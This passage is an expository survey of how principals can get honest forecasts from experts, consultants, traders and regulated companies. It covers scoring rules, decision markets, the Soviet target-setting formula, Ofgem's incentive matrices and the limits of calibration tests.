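The company may not know what the construction firm is paying. Suppose it deducts 15, leaving the consultant with a gain of 5 from the plant. With K at 27, anyone who believes the probability is between about 0.07 and 0.5 gains by lying. The consultant with a weak case would lose 1.1 in score and gain 5. If the company deducts 25 instead, consultants who believe anything from 0.5 to 0.93 report just under 0.5 to escape the excessive deduction. With K at 2,000, only those who believe at least 0.45 gain by lying if the company underestimates the stake by 5.

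Boutilier gives general limits for a principal who knows each of the expert's possible gains to within a range of width δ. The expert can then gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the principal's estimates all sit at the same point in their ranges, such as the midpoint. If the second derivative of G is at least m everywhere, an expert who misreports by e loses at least me²/2. The report therefore stays within √(4δ/m) of the truth, or within √(2δ/m) when the gain is at most δ. For the quadratic rule, m is 2K, which reproduces the figures of 0.07 and 0.45.

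The principal's loss is limited too, because a lie matters only if it changes the decision, and near the threshold the two decisions are worth almost the same. The value of the plant changes by 2 for each percentage point of probability, so a lie of 43 points can cost the company 86, and a lie of 5 points can cost it 10.

Raising K is an expensive way to get this protection. Suppose the company lowers every score by a constant, chosen so that a consultant who believes 0.5 averages 20 before the deduction. With K at 2,000, a consultant who believes 0.8 then averages 200, and one who believes 0.3 averages 100. Boutilier points out that G has to curve sharply only near the threshold, because lies elsewhere don't change the decision. If G curves this much between 0.45 and 0.55 and is straight outside that range, the averages fall to 75 and 55. Both are still far more than the advice is worth,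 so this company would do better to find out what the construction firm is paying.

### When the company sees only what it chose

Many companies learn how an action turns out only by taking it. This makes honest forecasts harder to get, even from an expert who does not care what the company does. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The company collects forecasts one after another and pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. It cancels the payments for forecasts about the investment it does not make.

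| | Current forecast of a profit | What the last expert believes |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the last expert is honest, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the expert instead gives the honest figure for solar but claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast. Nobody tests the lie about wind, and the company has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5.

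Robin Hanson proposed this arrangement in 1999 under the name "decision markets". Othman and Sandholm (2010) found the flaw by showing that no payment can give an expert a strict incentive to forecast the outcome of every action honestly if the principal always picks an action by a fixed rule.

Chen and colleagues repair the scheme by giving every action some chance. For instance, the company might take the better-looking investment 99 times in 100 and the other one once, chosen at random. It divides each score by the probability of the action it took, so the score for the unlikely investment counts a hundredfold. The two effects cancel, and on average experts earn what they would if the company tested all their forecasts. Claiming that wind has no chance now costs the last expert 0.32 on average, while the 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast is available without the lie. Chen and colleagues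 also prove that a decision market cannot do without the random choice. (Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to run such a market by trading securities, with the same average payoffs.)

The drawback is that the company must sometimes do what it believes to be wrong. A board that has just learned a plant will probably lose money is unlikely to build it because of a lottery, and experts who doubt that the board will follow the lottery have the same incentive to misreport as before. Reducing the chance of a bad action makes the promise easier to keep, but the payments must grow in proportion, and limited liability prevents the company from imposing large losses on the expert.

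A principal who insists on taking the best action has to ask the expert for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts what will follow. They show that, apart from the recommendation, payments can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's average value to the principal. Paying for accuracy about anything else encourages the expert to recommend predictable actions. Suppose the best action leads to four equally likely results and a worse one leads to a bad result for certain. Under a standard quadratic score, an honest forecast earns 1/4 on average for the first action and 1 for the second, so the expert recommends the second.

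The payments that work all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose one share carries 1% of the plant's gain or loss, which makes it worth 0.6 in the strong case. The company gives the expert one share and offers more, one each at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and so on. The free share makes the expert want the best action. If the expert buys exactly three more, the company learns that a share is worth between 0.5 and 0.7. The prices must be the same whatever the expert recommends, or the expert would recommend the action with the cheapest shares.

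A principal who knows that the best action beats every other by some minimum margin can get round the limit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) adds a small reward for accuracy to the expert's share. If the margin is 10, an expert with a 1% share loses at least 0.1 by recommending the wrong action, and an accuracy reward that varies by less than 0.1 can't make up for that loss.

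Oesterheld and Conitzer assume an expert with no outside stake in the decision, but the consultant receives 20 from the construction firm. In a weak case, where the plant's expected loss is 40, the consultant would need more than a half share in the plant for their part of the loss to outweigh that payment. If the company knows about the 20, it can deduct it from the consultant's pay, as Boutilier proposes, and a small share is then enough.

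Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when there are several experts, in general none of them may profit from the project's failure. This rules out short selling, which is how people with bad news normally make money in a market. An expert whose information turns out to be useless must also receive a positive reward on average, so Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each expert according to what the principal would have paid in advance to learn what that expert knows.

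Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* improves on this by making experts compete for a fixed sum. Suppose two experts have the same information and each earns their own score minus the other's. If one reports honestly, the other can't expect to outscore them, whichever action the company takes, and so gains nothing by steering the company from wind to solar. But this removes only the incentive that the scoring rule itself created, so an expert who would earn a commission on solar still has a reason to steer the company towards it.

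### Forecasters who can change the outcome

Some forecasters can influence the event they are forecasting. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* that a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen may encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product launch may encourage sabotage.

The quadratic rule has this defect because an honest forecaster expects to collect the most when the result is certain. If K is 100, an engineer who believes a launch has a 0.7 chance of being on time expects to collect 79 by reporting honestly. The engineer can collect 100 by sabotaging the launch and forecasting a zero chance that it will be on time.

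The quadratic rule is equivalent to giving the engineer tickets on success plus a fixed 100 for failure. Dropping the 100 removes the temptation to sabotage the launch, because an honest forecast of 0.7 then earns 49 on average and sabotage earns nothing. Shi and colleagues call rules that never reward harmful acts "principal-aligned" and characterise all of them.

The same protection costs more in a market. Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 0.7 to 0.5. Under the quadratic rule with K at 100, the trader wins 24 if the launch fails and loses 16 if it succeeds, a difference of 40 in favor of failure. To cancel that interest, the company has to promise at least 40 for a success to this trader and to every other trader who might take such a position. Shi and colleagues prove that with n participants, a principal-aligned scheme can cost on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one.

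Boutilier finds the same problem with experts who care about the decision. In an ordinary market of this type, each expert pays the previous one and the principal pays only the last, so the principal's total payment stays small however many experts take part. But an expert with a stake in the decision may prefer not to correct a forecast that suits them. The principal therefore has to subsidise each expert, even when they all want the same thing.

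Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail may start a run that makes it fail. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this. Influencing an event through actions usually costs something, which helps deter manipulation. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) find that a market whose traders can influence the result can still produce honest forecasts if the costs of their actions fall within a certain range.

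### Interested traders in prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and observers read the price as a forecast. Suppose the company opens a market on whether demand will be high, and builds if the price implies a probability of at least 0.5. The company lets anyone trade, including the consultant, and cannot deduct stakes it does not know about.

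Many such markets use an automated dealer whose prices follow a scoring rule. With a quadratic rule and K at 100, a consultant who knows that the true probability is 0.3 can push the forecast from 0.3 to 0.5 at an average cost of 4. That is worthwhile if the consultant's commission on the plant is 20. However, anyone else who knows the true probability can earn 4 on average by pushing the forecast back, and the consultant then has to pay another 4 to raise it again, so five rounds use up the commission.

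Defenders of prediction markets argue that manipulation raises the reward for being informed, because a manipulator trades at bad prices and loses money to traders who know better. As Boutilier notes, Hanson and Oprea show that attempts to manipulate a market can even make it more accurate, because they attract other traders. In their 2009 model, the other traders know roughly which way the manipulator wants to move the price and allow for it, but they don't know how hard the manipulator will try. This uncertainty creates mispricing that well-informed traders can profit from, which gives them a reason to learn more.

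The argument holds only if somebody else can find out the truth for less than they can earn by trading on it. In the plant example, if a market study costs 10 and correcting the price earns 4, nobody will commission the study, and only the consultant will know the truth. Informed traders also need enough money to correct the price and enough time to do it before the company decides, because if the consultant makes the last trade, nobody can trade against it.

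The bets must also be settled. Suppose the company cancels all trades if it doesn't build, as in Hanson's decision markets. A competitor who wants to stop a good plant can push the forecast from 0.8 to 0.4. The company then drops the plant and refunds the trades, so the competitor loses no money. A trader who corrects the price makes money only if the company then builds the plant. Betting deters people who push for a project much better, because they will lose money on their tickets once it goes ahead.

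*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) tested in a laboratory whether traders who gain from a high price make prices less accurate. People traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100, and each knew one value that it did not have. In some sessions, half of the traders also earned more if the price was high. These traders made higher offers, but prices were no less accurate, because the others changed the prices they would trade at. The experiment's conditions made manipulation easier to counter, since the other half had no reason to manipulate, already had useful information, and could guess which way the manipulators wanted to move the price.

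In a less reassuring field experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025, *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*) placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and recorded the prices every hour. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. Traders have less reason to correct a mistake with play money than with real money. But a company's internal market on its own plant would have few traders and no outside forecast to compare with, so it would be among the easiest to manipulate.

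In large markets with real money, it can be hard to tell manipulation from conviction. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, a French trader used several accounts on the prediction market Polymarket to bet about $30 million on Donald Trump. Many people suspected an attempt to make Trump look like the favourite. Polymarket said it had found no sign of manipulation, and the trader won tens of millions of dollars. The trader had paid for private polls, so anyone who dismissed the price as propaganda would have ignored useful information.

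In other recent cases, people changed or tried to change the outcome of a bet rather than its price. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words, including "blockchain" and "staking", because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. The bets came to only about $84,000, and Armstrong treated it as a joke. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent at the Times of Israel, said he had received death threats from gamblers who wanted him to rewrite an article about an Iranian missile, since the article could affect how Polymarket settled a bet. More traders would not have helped in either case, because heavy trading makes a price harder to push but also raises the amount that someone can win by changing the event or the record of it.

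## Contracts that let the expert set the target

A factory manager usually knows better than head office how much the factory can produce. If head office sets a target and pays a bonus for beating it, the manager gains by understating the factory's capacity. Soviet planners had this problem throughout the economy. In 1971 they began letting managers choose their own targets, with a larger bonus for a higher target. In *The new Soviet incentive model*, Weitzman (1976) worked out which target a manager would choose.

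The planners could have avoided targets by paying for each unit produced. But they needed to know output in advance, because one factory's output is often another's raw material. Weitzman notes that a shortage of such a product can be a disaster, while a surplus is practically worthless.

### A bonus for promising and delivering

Under the Soviet formula, the manager earns b for each unit promised and a for each unit produced above the promise, and loses c for each unit below it. Here a is smaller than b, and b is smaller than c. If the promise is t and output is y, the bonus is

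bt + a(y − t) if y is at least t, and

bt − c(t − y) if y is less than t.

The planners also set a starting target and a starting bonus, but these don't affect which promise is best. The table shows the bonus when a is 0.1, b is 0.3 and c is 0.5.

| Promise | Output of 80 | Output of 100 | Output of 120 | Average if all outputs from 80 to 120 are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
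| 100 | 20 | 30 | 32 | 28 |
| 120 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 26 |

A manager who knows that output will be 100 earns 30 by promising 100, but only 26 by promising 80 or 120. Each row of the table is in effect a separate contract, and economists call the set a menu of contracts. The expert's choice from the menu reveals what the expert knows.

Managers are rarely certain about output, so consider what happens if one of them raises the promise by a unit. If output exceeds the promise, that unit earns b instead of a, a gain of b − a. If output falls short, the manager earns b for the extra unit but pays c for missing it, a loss of c − b. Let F be the probability of falling short. Raising the promise pays as long as (1 − F)(b − a) is greater than F(c − b), so the best promise is the one at which

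F = (b − a)/(c − a).

With the values in the table, F is 0.2/0.4, or one half, so the manager promises the median, which output is as likely to fall short of as to exceed. If all outputs from 80 to 120 are equally likely, the median is 100. Raising c to 0.9 lowers F to one quarter, and the manager promises 90. The planners can therefore choose how safe a promise they get. Weitzman suggests setting b in proportion to the value of a promised unit, a to the value of an unexpected one, and c to the damage done by a missing one. For a raw material such as steel, c would be high.

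Managers who dislike risk promise less than the formula implies, but the chance to work harder can lead managers to promise more. Suppose a manager can make up any shortfall through extra effort, at a personal cost of 0.4 per unit. Because this is less than the penalty of 0.5, the manager always keeps the promise, and 0.4 replaces c in the formula. The manager promises about 107 and has to make the extra effort two-thirds of the time.

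Jacob Gonik's 1978 article in the *Harvard Business Review* described a similar scheme for IBM's sales staff in Brazil. Salespeople forecast their own sales, and their bonus depended on both the forecast and the result. For any level of sales, an accurate forecast paid the most.

### The ratchet problem

The Soviet formula rewards honesty within one period, but an honest answer can lead the planners to set a harder target for the next, which is called the ratchet problem. Suppose a factory can produce 100 and its starting target is 80. By promising and producing 100 instead of 80, the manager earns an extra 6. If the planners then make 100 the new starting target and leave the starting bonus unchanged, the manager has to produce 100 every year to earn what 80 used to bring. A manager who expects this may prefer to give up the 6 and keep the easy target.

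The reform dealt with the problem partly by fixing the starting targets and the values of a, b and c for five years at a time, so an honest manager could collect the extra 6 every year until the next plan. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less severe but didn't remove it. He also noted that the authorities had sometimes adjusted earlier bonus schemes to reduce differences between factories, which undid the incentives. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because planners raised the target for the next period.

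No choice of a, b and c prevents this, because the problem arises when planners use the manager's answer to set later targets. They could instead base each factory's next target on the results of similar factories. A manager's honesty would then do little to raise the factory's target.

### Menus for regulated companies

Weitzman suggested using the same formula for costs. For example, a government hiring a firm to build an experimental nuclear reactor may want to know the cost early, but a firm that expects to share any overrun or saving has an incentive to misstate its estimate.

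A monopoly's costs depend both on its circumstances and on how hard its managers try to reduce them, but the regulator can see only the total. In 1986 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed how to design a menu of contracts for this situation.

Suppose a company's costs will be either 80 or 100 if its managers make no effort to cut them. The company knows which, but the regulator knows only that there is a one-third chance of 80. Managers can cut costs by any amount e, but they dislike the effort as much as losing e²/40. The regulator wants customers to pay as little as possible while covering the company's costs and its managers' effort.

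| Contract | Customers pay a low-cost company | Customers pay a high-cost company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs, whatever they are | 80 | 100 | 93.3 |
| A fixed price of 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| A choice between a fixed price of 80 and a payment of 47.5 plus half of actual costs | 80 | 92.5 | 88.3 |

If customers repay a company's actual costs, the company has no reason to cut them. Under a fixed price, the company keeps every saving, so it cuts costs by 20, which takes effort worth 10. The price must be at least 90 for a high-cost company to cover its costs and effort, but at that price a low-cost company makes a profit of 20.

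The menu in the last row reduces that profit. A low-cost company takes the fixed price of 80, cuts its costs to 60 and gains 10 after allowing for the effort. It would gain the same amount from the other contract, so in practice the regulator would raise the fixed price slightly. A high-cost company would lose 10 at the fixed price, so it chooses the other contract, cuts its costs to 90 and breaks even.

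The regulator accepts that a high-cost company will make only half the savings it could. If that company kept a larger share of its savings, its contract would also be more attractive to a low-cost company, and the regulator would have to raise the fixed price so that the low-cost company still chose the fixed-price contract. The best menu balances the savings lost at the high-cost company against the profit left to the low-cost one.

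### How Ofgem paid for accurate forecasts

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a menu like this. Local electricity networks are regional monopolies, and Ofgem decides how much revenue they can collect over several years. A company that overstated its future costs could get a larger spending allowance and then keep part of what it did not spend. Ofgem responded in the mid-2000s with the Information Quality Incentive. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which hears appeals against Ofgem's decisions, explained the 2015 to 2023 version in *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015).

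Ofgem first made its own estimate of a company's efficient costs, which counts as 100. The company's forecast, measured against that estimate, then determined three things:

- The spending allowance was three quarters of Ofgem's estimate plus one quarter of the company's forecast.
- The share of any underspending that the company kept, and of any overspending that it bore, fell from 65% at a forecast of 90 to 45% at a forecast of 130.
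- The company received an upfront reward for a low forecast or paid an upfront penalty for a high one.

For example, a company that forecast 120 had an allowance of 105, a share of 50% and a penalty of 1.8. If it then spent 100, it kept 2.5 of the 5 it had saved, or 0.7 after the penalty. The table gives this and other cells from Ofgem's matrix, in millions of pounds for every £100 million of efficient costs.

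| Actual spending | Forecast of 90 | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 110 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **8.0** | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** | −9.6 |
| 130 | −18.1 | −16.3 | −15.1 | −14.3 | **−14.1** |

In every row, the accurate forecast pays the most because of the upfront payment. Without it, a company that expected to spend 100 would gain 3.4 by forecasting 130 and nothing by forecasting 100. The matrix also rewards low costs, since a company that forecasts and spends 90 does far better than one that forecasts and spends 110.

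The matrix is a quadratic scoring rule. A forecast that misses actual spending by d points costs the company 0.0025d², so an error of 10 costs 0.25 and one of 30 costs 2.25. For a given forecast, the payment falls linearly as spending rises, so a company that is unsure of its costs does best by forecasting their average. A Soviet manager, by contrast, did best by promising the median or some other percentile. The factor of 0.0025 is half the rate at which the company's share falls for each point of forecast, so to punish inaccuracy more, Ofgem would have had to make the share fall faster.

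### The British Gas appeal

Adding the same amount to every cell does not change which forecast pays best, but it does change how much customers pay, and this led to a dispute. After the companies submitted their plans, Ofgem decided they had been too pessimistic about the prices of labour and materials and about savings from new technology. It reduced its own estimates, which took about £750 million off the companies' allowances. Every company still in the process then had a forecast above 100, and under the original matrix none would have received an upfront reward. Ofgem therefore added 1.7 to every cell, which gave the figures above and cost customers about £290 million.

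British Gas, which supplies electricity to households and pays the networks' charges, appealed. It argued that the adjustment could not improve plans that Ofgem already had, and would lead companies to expect leniency in future. Ofgem replied that if it changed its estimate after seeing the plans and let every reward disappear, companies would have less reason to submit good forecasts next time.

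The CMA ruled that Ofgem was entitled to adjust the matrix but had gone too far. Ofgem's published policy implied that about a quarter of the 14 networks would have forecasts low enough for a reward. Its adjustment rewarded forecasts up to 110.4, and six networks were below that threshold. The CMA lowered the threshold to 107.77, which is equivalent to subtracting about 0.45 from every cell. This increased the companies' net upfront penalties by £78 million.

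Both sides had reason to worry about future incentives. A matrix affects companies' forecasts only if they believe the regulator will keep to it, much as a Soviet manager had to believe that the planners would not raise the target.

### What the companies did

The five groups of companies that went through the full process in 2014 submitted forecasts between 3.8% and 13.4% above Ofgem's final estimates. That alone does not show that they exaggerated. Ofgem had lowered its estimates after receiving the forecasts, and a company that really expected to spend 13% more than Ofgem's estimate did best by saying so, even though it stood to lose money. UK Power Networks, which had the highest forecast, would lose £345 million if it spent what it had predicted.

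Actual spending is a better test. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, compared companies' forecasts with the spending they expected by the end of the price controls that began from 2013. The forecasts were systematically too high, averaging between 1% and 23% above expected spending for different groups of companies. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the gap could be real savings. There were no similar companies outside the scheme to compare with, so the figures don't show whether forecasts would have been higher without the scheme.

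The penalties for exaggeration were small. In the matrix for local gas networks, a company that spent £85 million earned £12.4 million if it had forecast that amount and £12.1 million if it had forecast £105 million. Many companies also saw the details too late. Some told Ofgem that the scheme would have influenced them more if they had known its design earlier, and Ofgem later planned to publish the matrix in advance as part of a simpler version.

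A company could also influence Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose a company expects to spend £100 million and Ofgem's estimate is the same. Under the 2015 matrix, forecasting £110 million costs the company £0.25 million if the estimate doesn't change. But the company gains about £0.6 million for each £1 million added to the estimate, so the exaggeration pays if it raises the estimate by more than about £0.4 million. If it raises the estimate by £5 million, the company earns £4.6 million instead of £1.7 million.

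Ofgem dropped the scheme mainly for this reason. In its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), which set the rules for transmission and gas networks from 2021, Ofgem said that the matrix worked only if its view of costs was independent of the companies' views, and that in these industries it was not. Ofgem also considered the scheme complex and often misunderstood. The allowance rose with the forecast, which seemed to reward exaggeration, but the upfront penalty took the gain away. The 2018 slides showed that Ofgem could have produced the same payments without letting the forecast affect the allowance.

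### What replaced the matrix

From 2021, the share of savings a company kept depended on how much of its spending Ofgem could estimate independently, for instance from past costs or competitive tenders. The share was 50% for spending Ofgem could estimate this way and 15% for the rest, averaged into a single rate for each company. Two companies objected that this gave them the weakest incentive to save where costs were most uncertain and good management could achieve the most. As in Laffont and Tirole's menu, the lower rate gives up some savings to limit the profit a company can make from knowing more than the regulator.

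Ofgem also introduced a Business Plan Incentive, which capped total rewards and penalties at 2% of allowed spending. A company paid 0.5% for an incomplete plan and could earn a reward for proposing extra benefits to customers. If Ofgem removed a poorly justified cost that it could not estimate independently, the company paid a penalty of 10% of that cost.

That penalty is a fairly weak kind of audit. National Grid's electricity transmission business kept 33% of its savings. If it added £10 million of unnecessary costs to its plan, it would keep £3.3 million if Ofgem missed them and pay £1 million if Ofgem removed them. Ofgem would have to catch such padding about 77% of the time to deter it. According to Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024), the company did end up with a net penalty of £64 million, while the other seven companies received small rewards or nothing.

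For costs that Ofgem could estimate, the difficulty was getting companies to admit when their costs were low. Suppose Ofgem's benchmark is 100 and a company expects to spend 90. If it forecasts 90, Ofgem sets its allowance at 90. If it forecasts 100, its allowance is 100, and it spends 90 and keeps half the difference, or 5. Ofgem therefore paid companies an upfront reward for forecasting below the benchmark, at the same rate as their share of savings. A forecast of 90 earns a reward of 5, so the company gains nothing by hiding its low costs and gets the money sooner by revealing them.

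For the price controls that run from April 2026 to March 2031, some network companies asked Ofgem to bring back the old matrix. Ofgem instead revised the Business Plan Incentive and stopped linking a company's share of savings to the assessment of its plan. Rewards and penalties are now percentages of the value of shareholders' investment. For costs that Ofgem can compare across companies, the most efficient company can gain up to 0.4% a year and the least efficient can lose up to 0.1%. The penalty is smaller because a company above the benchmark gets only the benchmark allowance, so it has little to gain by exaggerating. For other costs, Ofgem judges the evidence in the plan and can add or subtract up to 0.2%. It also penalises missing information and scores the plan's clarity and ambition.

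Ofgem completed these price controls with its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (December 2025). Under the old matrix, a company's payment depended on how closely its spending later matched its forecast. The new incentive fixes the reward before the money is spent, by comparing each plan with other companies' plans and with the evidence supplied. It therefore relies much more on Ofgem's own ability to judge costs. Ofgem accepts that companies still have a reason to inflate their forecasts so that they can underspend later, and it set the rewards and penalties aiming to outweigh that reason.

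## Penalties for failed predictions

Ofgem's old matrix charged companies for missing their own forecasts, whether or not the forecasts were honest. Any penalty for a failed prediction can punish honest experts in the same way. A consultant who gives high demand a probability of 0.8 should expect low demand one time in five, so a single failure is weak evidence of a lie.

### Fines for being wrong

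Suppose a client pays an economist 10 to say whether a recession will begin next year, and fines the economist if the answer is wrong. The economist has no stake in the answer and may decline to answer. The economist gains by answering only if the expected fine is below 10.

| Fine for a wrong answer | How sure the economist must be to answer |
|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 75% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

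If the fine is 100, an economist who is 80% sure expects to lose 10 by answering, so she says nothing, although the client could have used the information. With a fine of 20, an economist who is only guessing expects to break even, so the client cannot tell a guess from near certainty. At best, a flat fine separates experts above one level of confidence from those below it.

If the client pays for any statement, the economist can say that a recession "cannot be ruled out", which no event can prove wrong. An expert can also avoid being wrong by giving a wide range. If sales are equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, a forecast of 90 to 110 fails half the time and one of 80 to 120 never fails, so a flat fine for missing the range favours the less useful forecast. This is defensive forecasting, in which experts choose the forecast that is hardest to fault.

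To get an honest probability, the client has to make the fine depend on the expert's stated confidence. One way is to use the quadratic rule, written as a fine with a maximum of 100. An expert who forecasts 0.8 then pays 4 if the event happens and 64 if it does not. An expert who claims certainty pays nothing if right and 100 if wrong, and one who forecasts 0.5 pays 25 either way.

Honest experts still pay fines under this rule, so they need to be paid a fee. A fee of 25 covers an honest expert's average fine, whatever they believe. But then someone who knows nothing can forecast 0.5 every time and break even.

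### What a long record shows

The client might hope to expose such people by keeping records of their forecasts. Forecasters are calibrated if, over many forecasts, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they use. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of pundits' forecasts from 1985 to 2005, in which some well-known commentators were badly calibrated. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

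Passing a calibration test proves much less than failing one. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. Someone who always forecasts a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who forecasts every day correctly. Their average squared error distinguishes them, at 0.25 for the first and zero for the second. Foster and Vohra add a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain before each rainy day and 10% before each dry one. This forecaster is not calibrated, but is far more useful than the one who always says 50%.

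*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that an informed expert with a stake can exploit this, passing a calibration test by merging different honest forecasts into a single figure that is right on average. Suppose the consultant advises on a long series of plants, and forecasts 0.5 for all the strong cases and three-quarters of the weak ones, and 0.3 for the rest. Demand turns out high in exactly half of the cases with a forecast of 0.5, so the record is perfectly calibrated. As in the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion, the company gains nothing on average. With a commission of 20 per plant, the consultant earns 16.7 per case, compared with 6.7 for honest forecasts.

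### How to pass without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can do better than always forecasting 50%, which works only if it rains half the time. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a test that compares only the average forecast with the share of rainy days. To pass it, the forecaster compares the sum of the past forecasts with the number of past rainy days. If the sum is lower, the next forecast is 100%; if it is higher, 0%; and if the two are equal, 50%. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days, whatever the weather was.

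A calibration test is harder to pass, because it groups days by forecast and checks each group separately. No deterministic rule is guaranteed to pass it. An opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that it rains on every day with a forecast of 30%. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomise can become as well calibrated as they like against any sequence of weather. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but has to choose each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

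Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a short proof. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the opponent's plan, including any randomness in it. The forecaster can then work out the chance of rain each day and forecast that chance, rounded to the nearest 10%. A forecast of 70% means a chance between 65% and 75%. If there are enough such days, the share that turn out rainy will probably be between 60% and 80%, so the error is at most about 10 points. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every plan the opponent could choose.

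The remaining step uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which applies to finite games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who randomises in the right way can guarantee as good a result in such a game without knowing the opponent's odds as they could by knowing them in advance. Suppose one player hides a coin as heads or tails and the other guesses. A guesser who knew the hider's odds would always have at least a 50% chance of winning, and one who doesn't know them can guarantee the same 50% by choosing with a coin toss. Likewise, because the forecaster has a good reply to every weather plan, there must be one randomised forecasting method that works against all of them.

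Hart shows that reducing the average error to 1/N takes at most N³ periods, or at most 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and a million days for 1 point. The proof does not provide a method for doing this, but other researchers have constructed several. The result was so surprising that journals repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's work, with comments that it "cannot be true", and seven years passed between their technical report and publication.

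### Harder tests

Calibration is a weak standard, and Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a very large class of other tests can't reliably screen out ignorant forecasters either. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of forecasts and gives anyone who reports the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the subject can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever events occur. The proof again uses a game against an opponent who chooses the events. A forecaster who knew the opponent's plan could report the true probabilities and pass at least 95% of the time, so by the minimax theorem a forecaster who doesn't know the plan can do as well by randomising the forecasts.

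Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests with no time limit, provided that the tester uses only the events so far and the forecasts actually made. Shmaya (2008) extended it to tests that may not reach a verdict in finite time. Choosing the test at random doesn't help if the forecaster knows the odds of each test, but if the forecaster doesn't know them, no single strategy passes every possible test.

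There are several ways around these results:

- The tester can demand a complete theory in advance, including forecasts for situations that may never arise, such as the chance of rain on Wednesday if Tuesday is dry. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But exposing an ignorant forecaster may take extremely long.
- The tester may already know something about how the events arise, and can reject any forecaster whose theory does not fit.
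- The ignorant strategy may be too hard to compute. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers into primes.
- The tester can compare forecasters with each other.

Comparing experts is the most practical of these. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives each of a series of events an 80% chance, while a rival always says 50%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 1.6, and each that does not happen multiplies them by 0.4. If eight events in ten happen, the odds are about seven to one after ten events and over 15,000 to one after fifty. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a comparison of this general kind can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. Feinberg and Stewart's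 test, described in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others also gave particular forecasts. An informed expert always passes. But these methods need at least one informed expert. Olszewski and Sandroni found in another paper that if none of the experts knows anything, they can all still produce forecasts that pass.

Few real charlatans will work out a minimax strategy. The theorems mainly limit what a client can conclude from a good record on a test known in advance. A bad record is still evidence against an expert, because someone who reports the true probabilities will rarely fail, so Tetlock's figures still count against the commentators he studied.

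### Contracts that keep the ignorant away

A client could instead penalize forecasters who fail a test, hoping to deter ignorant ones. Suppose a test wrongly rejects honest experts 5% of the time and the penalty for failing is 100. Experts then need a fee of at least 5 to take part. But an ignorant forecaster can also keep the chance of rejection to about 5%, so a slightly higher fee attracts both. Raising the penalty to 1,000 raises the fee each needs to about 50. Olszewski and Sandroni show that for tests based only on forecasts and past events, no penalty deters ignorant forecasters without also deterring honest experts.

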